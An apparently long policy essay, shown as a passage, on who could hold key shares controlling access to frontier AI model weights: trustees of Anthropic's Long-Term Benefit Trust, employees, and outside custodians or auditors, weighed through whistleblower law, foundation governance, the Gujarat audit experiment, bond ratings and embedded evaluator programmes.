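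Critics also complain that the trustees were slow to use their power. According to Longterm Wiki, they gained the right to elect most of the board in November 2024, but directors they had chosen did not form a majority until 2026. They may have lost that majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a technology executive and the first director they had picked, resigned, leaving six directors, of whom the trustees had apparently chosen three. The rules give the Trust a majority of the board's *authorised* seats, but an empty seat has no vote, so the trustees control the board only if they keep those seats filled.

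The delay matters for choosing keyholders because a group that takes more than a year to fill a board seat has not shown that it can decide quickly. Good directors for such a company are hard to find, though, and the trustees may have been content with the founders and seen no reason to hurry. They are not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed leadership on any particular decision, but they may have done so in private or never needed to.

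Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body but lacks expertise in AI safety. Christiano was a leading safety researcher, while the four trustees named when Bernanke joined come from global health, national security, law and economics. They know a great deal about running institutions under pressure, but without help they would struggle to tell whether a request to retrain a model was as harmless as it sounded.

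People who worked for or advised Anthropic have disagreed about whether it could suffer a crisis like OpenAI's. TIME reported that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried clients it could not. Anthropic's directors have duties to investors, while OpenAI's had none. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was possible. They could both be right about different things. Directors with duties to stockholders are less likely to dismiss a successful chief executive, and a company can avoid a crisis either because its board is well designed or because nobody challenges its leaders.

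### Older bodies that guard a mission

The Scott Trust has owned the *Guardian* newspaper in Britain since 1936 to protect its independence. The trust appoints the editor and by tradition gives only one instruction, to carry on the paper in the same spirit as before. In 1966 the chairman of the *Guardian*'s publishing company sought a merger with *The Times*, which the editor and the trust's chair helped to stop. In December 2024 the trust approved the sale of its Sunday paper, the *Observer*, although *Guardian* journalists had gone on strike to prevent it. Like Anthropic's trustees, the trust protects the mission mainly by choosing who runs the organisation. Approving individual requests for model weights would be a different kind of work, and the *Guardian*'s history offers little guidance on it.

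In Denmark, foundations with no owners of their own control several large companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues found in 2018 that companies owned by such foundations survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Their longer survival and lower borrowing suggest that a body without personal stakes can protect a company for generations. The lower turnover of managers could mean that patient owners choose managers well or that they are reluctant to confront them. The comparison is imperfect because founders often give their shares to a foundation when the company is already sound.

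Danish foundations can act forcefully. On 21 October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other outside directors would leave, after they disagreed with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how many new directors the board needed. The foundation has about three-quarters of the votes, and stockholders elected its candidates 24 days later. The foundation was concerned about the company's commercial performance, and the new chair was a former chief executive of the company, so the episode provides little evidence of whether a foundation would sacrifice profit for safety. A Danish government agency supervises these foundations and can in some cases dismiss their board members, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no comparable supervisor.

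After Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for an independent legal form similar to a non-profit's, partly because they thought that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its research, so it had no need to agree. Anthropic's founders wrote their arrangement into investment agreements while investors still had to accept it as a condition of taking part. A company that wants trustees to hold key shares should likewise settle the terms early. However, DeepMind's managers wanted freedom from an owner, not restraints on themselves.

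### The four questions, asked of trustees

The trustees are appointed fairly independently of Anthropic's management. No chief executive nominates them for election, and Anthropic's leaders must be consulted but can't insist on a candidate. The company's influence was strongest at the start, because the board picked the first trustees and those trustees picked the next. A company can choose sympathetic people without asking anything improper of them, as with the stock analysts in Cohen and colleagues' study. Trustees who admire the founders may keep choosing others who do.

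Their security in the post is more doubtful. Leadership can't sack a trustee, but trustees serve one-year terms and need the support of the other trustees to stay on. If a trustee refused an important request in March, the chief executive might spend the summer lobbying the others before that trustee's term came up for renewal. Longer terms would reduce this risk, but they would also make it harder to replace a trustee who stops paying attention.

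The trustees' pay leaves them far more independent than directors who own stock, but Anthropic's success could still benefit organisations they care about. The company plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Many of the people who make good trustees come from charities and think tanks, few of which could ignore a donor that large. There is no evidence that the prospect of donations has influenced anyone on the Trust. But a rule against owning stock wouldn't prevent such influence, so a scheme could also bar a keyholder's employer from taking money from the company, its fund or its founders.

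The trustees' weakest point as keyholders is their access to information. Morley and colleagues say that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. Those exceptions are sensible for a body that reviews strategy but would be dangerous for a keyholder, because the first could let Anthropic withhold information about a request to give a model to a secret customer. Trustees can also ask only about things they have heard of. Some critics want the Trust to employ its own staff, including someone inside Anthropic whom the company can't dismiss.

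The law also biases trustees towards approving requests. Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders may sue to enforce the Trust's terms, but the agreement gives the public no such right. A trustee could therefore face a lawsuit from the company for blocking a profitable use of a model, but would have little to fear from approving every request, since people harmed by a misused model could not sue under the agreement.

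### What it would take to refuse access within hours

The trustees currently have no direct way to stop anyone from using the weights. If they learned at noon that leadership intended to copy a model that evening, they could ask the directors to intervene and threaten to replace any who refused. Delaware law lets stockholders act in writing, without a meeting, unless a company's charter forbids it, so the trustees might be able to remove directors within a day. But the new directors would then have to meet, agree on an order and find employees willing to carry it out, and the copy would probably exist by then.

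If unlocking the weights required trustees' approval, they could refuse immediately by doing nothing, but approving a legitimate request in time would be harder. If access needed three of the five trustees, and each could be reached within two hours 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least three would be available 84% of the time. With one seat empty, as it was when Bernanke joined, the figure would fall to 65%. If leaders could not get approval in time to fix a faulty model about one time in three, they would have a strong case for a way to bypass the trustees, which would then be the scheme's weak point. The Trust would need to fill vacancies quickly and keep a rota of people on call, perhaps with vetted deputies.

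The Trust would also need its own technical adviser, available at the same hours, who could inspect the systems rather than rely on the company's description of the request. Anthropic says it does not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions, but approving access to weights would bring the trustees much closer to them, and people who accepted an advisory role might not want the job. A company could limit the burden by asking them only about rare requests, such as exporting a copy or removing safeguards.

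Most of all, the founders and employees should not be able to take the key shares away during a dispute. Anthropic's charter could require a delay of several months between a vote to change the Trust and the loss of any trustee's share, and the old quorum would stay in force until then. Stockholders could still remove trustees who had become unreasonable, but leaders who wanted a particular model that week would have to persuade the current trustees.

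## Employees and safety staff as keyholders

Anthropic's own engineers and safety researchers could judge a request for model weights themselves and are usually easy to reach, while its trustees would need a technical adviser on call. But these employees depend on the chief executive far more than trustees or outside directors do.

### What insiders notice

Suppose a request describes an export of the weights as a routine security test. An engineer who has run such tests knows whether they need a full copy. She can look up which machines the copy will go to and ask the colleague supposedly running the test. She may also have heard that the project was cancelled last week, which an outsider would learn only if someone told them.

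Engineers already take turns being on call when systems fail. If access needed three of five employees, and each could be reached within two hours 95% of the time, at least three would be available 99.9% of the time. With trustees who could each be reached that quickly 70% of the time, the figure would be 84%.

Being close to the work doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they see. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but did not think it necessary to stop the test.

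### What a refusal could cost

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AI companies also pay much of their staff's income in stock that vests over several years, and employees who leave early lose the unvested part. If a keyholder has $3 million in unvested stock and thinks that refusing a request would add ten percentage points to the risk of dismissal, the expected cost of refusing is $300,000, not counting lost salary. A foreign engineer on a work visa may also have only 60 days after being dismissed to find another American employer.

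Leadership can also pressure employees in quieter ways, such as passing them over for promotion or moving them to a dull project, and an employee would find it hard to prove the reason. Many employees also admire their leaders. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, though their own stock was also at stake.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI once had financial leverage over its staff even after they left. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested stock. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested stock, and Altman said he hadn't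 known about the provision.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

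Five of the 13 signatories still worked at an AI company. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, but all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. A keyholder who refused would usually be identifiable, at least within the company, because the system has to identify whose shares it has received. The signatories also wanted freedom to speak, which is less than the power to block a project. They doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome companies' financial incentives, and a company's own keyholder scheme would be such a structure.

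Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is good evidence that some people will risk a lot of money for a principle. But he had already decided to leave, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others signed and kept quiet.

### Resignations and dismissals

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to concern about the company's safety practices. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions.

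Other cases ended in dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He had sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign theft, and he says it was a major reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and employees deciding whether to object will have noticed this too.

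People who resign over safety are willing to give something up, although a researcher whom rivals want to hire gives up less than most. But resignation is a poor way to use a key share, because the company then needs a new keyholder and may get to choose one. If the people readiest to object leave first, those who stay will on average be more compliant, though some of them may have objected and won without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

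### Letters that leaders could sign

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

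The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a supportive statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman made a similar remark on a podcast after the attack on Hugging Face.

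The statement shows that many employees at competing companies can agree on a position and sign their names to it. It is very weak evidence that they would defy their leaders, since an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. It also didn't commit anyone to stopping any particular work.

An earlier letter in 2026 involved more risk. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But they directed their criticism at the government, which they accused of trying to divide the companies, so they could still see themselves as supporting their leaders against outside pressure.

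### Fraud cases and employee directors

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (about 10%) or the federal securities regulator (about 7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

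Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where someone who sues on the government's behalf can keep part of the money recovered, and 14% elsewhere. The sample leaves out employees who knew and said nothing, and complaints that managers settled quietly, so it can't show how often an employee who sees wrongdoing will act. A keyholder's task is also easier in one respect, because refusing to use a key requires no proof of wrongdoing.

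German employees have long held formal power in their companies. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. The chair, whom stockholders normally choose, can break a tie. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a weaker rule, which until August 1994 required new stock corporations to give employees a third of their board seats. The government then dropped the rule for new small companies but kept it for existing ones, so the researchers could compare companies founded just before and just after the change. They found no effect on wages and no clear effect on profits, but companies with employee directors invested more and outsourced less.

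Later studies had similar results. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees of larger companies representation in management, and found at most small benefits for workers. Their interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped information flow and added little to employees' power. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that workers at companies with employee directors earned more, but that the companies' size and unionisation explained the difference.

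These studies suggest that elected employees are unlikely to paralyse a company. They provide much less evidence about whether employees can restrain a chief executive, because employee directors with a third of the votes can always be outvoted, unlike keyholders whose consent is essential.

### Four ways to choose them

Having management appoint the employee keyholders adds little to the second approver Anthropic already uses. Management knows which employees are competent and discreet, but it also knows which ones rarely argue, and it can later reward those it appoints.

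If staff elected the keyholders, a chief executive could not directly choose agreeable people. But leaders decide who is hired and laid off, so they influence who can vote, and a popular chief executive can make a preferred candidate known without breaking any rule. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff would almost certainly have elected Altman's supporters. Anthropic's founders likewise appear to count on employees' Class E votes if they need to overrule the trustees.

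Company leaders can also corrupt the person employees elect. Volkswagen secretly paid Klaus Volkert, the elected head of its works council and a member of its supervisory board, almost €2 million in special bonuses between the mid-1990s and 2005. German law makes works councillors very hard to dismiss, which protects them from threats but not from favours. Courts convicted Volkert and Peter Hartz, the personnel director who had approved the payments.

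Drawing keyholders at random makes it harder to arrange favours in advance, because nobody knows who will be chosen. Suppose a company draws five keyholders from 200 screened employees, 20 of whom would approve anything the chief executive wanted. The chance that three or more of the five come from those 20 is below 1%. But if leadership controls the screening, it could reject 160 of the other 180 as unsuitable, and the chance would rise to 50%. Unless outsiders watched the draw, leadership could also repeat it until it liked the result. The company would have to issue new key shares after each draw, so a term of several months is more practical than a new draw for every request. Some of the employees drawn would know little about the systems involved.

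The last option is to attach a share to an office, such as head of safety. The holder would understand the risks better than almost anyone, and staff would know whom to warn. But leadership fills the office and can leave it vacant or abolish it. After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the company broke up the team they had led, and in October 2024 it disbanded another group, which advised on its readiness for advanced AI. The office-holder may also belong to the leadership. In 2024 Anthropic put Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in charge of overseeing its Responsible Scaling Policy. A head of safety would also have to judge requests from their own department, since safety researchers are among the people who most often need models without the usual safeguards.

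Of the four options, drawing keyholders by lot from a pool that leadership doesn't screen looks the hardest to manipulate. It would probably work best if the head of safety advised those keyholders but held no key share.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the text of the act published by the law firm Sidley. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

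If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief in the meantime, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. These protections would help someone like the OpenAI executive dismissed in January, if the act covers complaints like hers.

For keyholders, the act's definition of catastrophic risk is a serious limitation. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks, murder and theft by a model acting on a person's orders, however large the scale. That exclusion would apply if a chief executive ordered a model to commit these acts against opponents. Help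 with biological and similar weapons does count, whoever directs it. The act doesn't protect contractors, nor does it explicitly protect anyone who goes public. LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty for retaliation meagre, though an employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 protects people who report, but a keyholder mainly acts by refusing requests. California's general employment law (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024) forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break a law or regulation. That protection doesn't cover a keyholder who blocks a reckless but legal request.

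A company could narrow that gap itself. SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks, by up to $1 million per violation. If the framework contained the quorum rule, bypassing the quorum would probably break the law, and an employee who refused to help would have a good claim to protection. A keyholder who refused a properly made request would still have no such claim. The company could also change its framework if it published a justification.

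Federal whistleblower protection for AI workers was still only a proposal in early December 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill sets no threshold of deaths or damage. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial summary, remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and contracts could not waive these rights. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill covers contractors and disclosures of security lapses that could let others steal AI technology, but offers no financial reward of the kind that seems to have mattered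 in health care.

Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. The original bill was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill at the end of that month. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

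California's rules could change too. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would move the state's frontier safety law to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By November, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the bill.

### Pay and stock that leadership cannot take back

A contract can protect an employee keyholder's refusal when the law doesn't. The company could put two years of each employee keyholder's salary into an account run by an outside trustee, who would pay the keyholder if the company dismissed them for any reason other than proven misconduct. The payment should not depend on showing that a refusal caused the dismissal, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason. It also should not be a reward for refusing, because that would tempt a keyholder who already wanted to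 leave to refuse. For five people earning $500,000 each, the account would hold $5 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

Stock matters more than salary for many of these employees. A company could let a keyholder's unvested stock vest on appointment, or on any dismissal without proven misconduct. At a private company, the contract would also have to guarantee the right to join sales of employee stock, since leaders who decide who may sell could otherwise keep a keyholder from selling vested stock for years.

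The keyholder would still have a stake in the company's success, but a single request rarely changes the value of that stake much. A keyholder with $3 million in stock would lose about $2,000 by blocking a $1 billion contract at a company valued at $1.5 trillion. The threat of forfeiture puts the whole $3 million at risk, so removing that threat makes keyholders far more independent than forbidding employees to own stock would.

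Even with these guarantees, a keyholder who refuses the chief executive still has to work with the chief executive's allies afterward. A company could appoint employees who already plan to leave within a year or two, or former employees who still understand its systems. Both would have less to fear from colleagues. However, former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they would need continuing access to check the claims in a request.

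## Outside custodians and auditors, and who pays them

A custodian is an outside organisation or person that holds a key share. Unlike an employee, a custodian has no boss inside the AI company and no unvested stock to lose. But somebody has to pay the custodian, and if the company does, the custodian may lose a client by refusing a request.

### Keeping a share and judging a request

Few organisations are good at both keeping a key share safe and judging requests for model weights. Safekeeping requires a vault, staff who answer at night and a reliable way to check who is asking. To judge a request, an organisation must know the company's systems well enough to notice a false explanation.

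Escrow and trust companies are paid to keep things safe. A software escrow agent, for example, stores a supplier's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. The contract sets the conditions for release, and the agent checks the documents against them. An agent holding a key share would probably catch a forged signature but would not know whether a "routine security test" really needed a full copy of the model.

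Security firms guard secrets around the clock and understand attacks on computer systems. Audit firms are used to demanding evidence, but they mostly examine what a company has already done, while a keyholder has to decide before the company acts.

Specialist evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, so they are the best qualified to judge a request. Most are small, however, and a foreign intelligence service could probably break into them more easily than into a bank. Universities employ similar experts, and a tenured professor can refuse a company without risking their job. But universities want research grants and computing power from AI companies, and they rarely have anyone on call at night.

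A trust company and an evaluator could divide the work, with the trust company keeping the share and using it only after the evaluator had signed an approval. A burglary at the evaluator's office would then not expose the share, and the evaluator could still block access by refusing to sign. The contract must not let the AI company replace the evaluator on its own, or its leaders could get round a refusal by changing the trust company's instructions.

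This division also limits how many outsiders need to see the model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list model theft and accidental exposure among seven security risks of giving evaluators access. They say developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A trust company that only stores a share needs no access to the model, so the AI company would run these risks only with the evaluator.

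### When the client chooses the auditor

In the bond market, the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement called issuer-pays. This creates a conflict of interest, which also arises wherever a company chooses and pays whoever checks its work. An auditor who reports bad news may lose that client and put off others, so auditors have a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them for a false report.

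The market for custodians of frontier AI models would be very small. A specialised custodian might have only three or four AI companies as clients, and if it lost one after refusing a request, it might have to dismiss staff. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can more easily withstand losing one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Most of the plants in the study made textiles, and each hired and paid a private firm to measure its pollution.

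Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 233 of them at random and changed four things:

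- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

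The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of those plants, so the researchers could check the auditors' honesty in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not just from better auditors.

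About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

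The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no re-checks, and an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when payments for accuracy began, which is weaker, non-experimental evidence that those payments helped on their own.

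Re-checks are the hardest part to copy for key shares. An engineer can measure a factory's pollution again ten days later, but nobody can measure whether a custodian should have approved a request, especially if any harm stays hidden. A scheme could instead send custodians occasional fake requests that they ought to refuse and count how many they approve. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Someone outside the company's leadership would have to write the fake requests, because leaders caught making a real improper request could otherwise claim it was a test.

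### Bond ratings and company accounts

Bond ratings provide a natural experiment that isolates the effect of who pays. The rating agency Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

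Ratings rose by only about a fifth of a category on average, but the rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Similarly, a custodian might handle most requests properly and give in only on those that matter most to the company.

However, a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. Perhaps issuers gave more information to agencies they were paying. A custodian on good terms with an AI company might also learn more than a hostile one.

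Later comparisons don't clearly favour either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay, with S&P and Fitch, which issuers pay. It found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Investors also have an interest in what the ratings are, since they gain or lose when a rating changes. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), American regulators sanctioned Egan-Jones in 2013 for falsely stating that it didn't know which way its clients had bet on particular securities.

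A rating agency may rate companies more accurately when a competitor has a different source of income. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company tracked its credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began rating it too, apparently because S&P worried about its reputation. Similarly, a custodian that the AI company pays might be more careful if a second custodian, with another source of income, reviewed the same requests.

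It's less clear who would pay the second one. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which investor-paid ratings fail to dominate the market, partly because other investors benefit without paying. The problem is worse for AI safety, where almost everyone who benefits from a careful custodian could let others pay.

Studies of company accounts also disagree, often about whether auditors are less independent when they sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported that companies buying more of these services showed more signs of managing their earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between fees for such services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Both findings could be right if auditors give way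 on small matters of judgement but not on a client's survival. If so, a keyholder might be more likely to give way on a dangerous request that looked minor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company undertook to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use.
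2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, it doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter standards, but the accord does allow this variation.

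The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Since the auditor is due first, management may well choose it before the committee has met to review the company's compliance.

California legislators have also considered who should audit AI. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. SB 813, as first introduced that year, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Official approval can exclude unqualified auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat were also certified. If companies could choose among the approved bodies, they could still pick the most lenient one.

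### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to be embedded. They had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because its causes arose much earlier.

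Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is so large that the fees from Anthropic are probably a tiny part of its income, but the partnership still gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic.

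In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements are short. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

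Access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it does not fulfil Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

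AI companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said it let evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.

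Apollo's terms at OpenAI are a compromise. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A custodian would benefit from a similar right to disclose that the company refused to answer its questions.

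Custodians would also depend on employees to warn them when an official explanation was false. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, outsiders will hear less from staff, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

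### Access that a company can withdraw

Some evaluators avoid the issuer-pays problem by refusing AI companies' money. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic has discussed pilots with other non-profits, which would use their own funds. But donations don't guarantee independence, because Anthropic's leaders could become some of the field's largest donors through their charitable pledges.

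Even an evaluator that accepts no money from a company depends on it for access. Without the newest models, the evaluator has little to study and may struggle to attract researchers and donors. A company that disliked its conclusions could end its access by letting a four-month pilot expire and not offering another.

Secrecy rules could make this dependence worse. Reuters reports that the parties discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but a small evaluator's staff would have only one company to study and no alternative if that company ended the arrangement.

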